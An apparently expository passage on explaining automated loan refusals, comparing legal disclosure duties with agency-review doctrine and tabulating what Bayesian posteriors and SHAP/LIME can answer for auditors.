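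Regulation B and C-203/22 are closer to the way American courts review government agencies than to the way appeal courts review lower courts. Courts generally uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds that the agency gave at the time, a rule that the Supreme Court established in *SEC v. Chenery* in the 1940s. Good reasons that the agency's lawyers think of later do not count. Similarly, Regulation B requires a lender to disclose the factors it actually considered, and C-203/22 requires it to explain the procedure it actually applied, so a lender can't satisfy either with a sound reason that played no part in the refusal.

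Babic and colleagues could reply that they mean systems too complicated for anyone to read, for which no accurate account is available. For critical decisions, they still favour simple models, such as linear models and decision trees, when these work. The two positions therefore hardly conflict in the loan example. The lender can show what its model did and then defend it, and an auditor should ask for both.

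### Audit questions and the two kinds of account

The comparison below assumes a readable Bayesian model whose posterior the deployed software uses. The last column covers SHAP or LIME applied to the deployed model, whatever its type.

| Audit question | Where it arises | Posterior | SHAP or LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs counted most against this applicant? | Regulation B, AI Act Article 86 | Yes for an additive model, once someone chooses the comparison group | Yes, with the same choice, but often only approximately |
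| Would the order of those inputs hold with more loan data? | Validation | Yes, from the joint draws | Not from one fitted model |
| What change would have reversed the refusal? | One way to satisfy C-203/22 | Yes, with the cut-off and a search | Not directly |
| Did a fixed rule cause the refusal? | Regulation B | No | Only if the analyst includes the rule |
| Were the prior, the equation and the data well chosen? | SR 26-2, E-23, FDA trials guidance | It reflects these choices but does not justify them | No, though odd results can raise suspicion |
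| Do the predictions match what happened? | SR 26-2 | Only after comparison with later outcomes | No |
| Does an input stand in for a protected trait? | Fair-lending review, Barr's warning | Not without data on group membership | It may give a lead, but the same data are necessary |
| Can a bank examine a purchased model that it can only query? | SR 26-2 on vendors | No, unless the vendor discloses it | Yes, within the limits of the method |
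| Who supplied the data behind the refusal? | US rules on consumer reports | No | No |
| Is the cut-off fair, and should the lender use this input at all? | The argument for justification | No | No |
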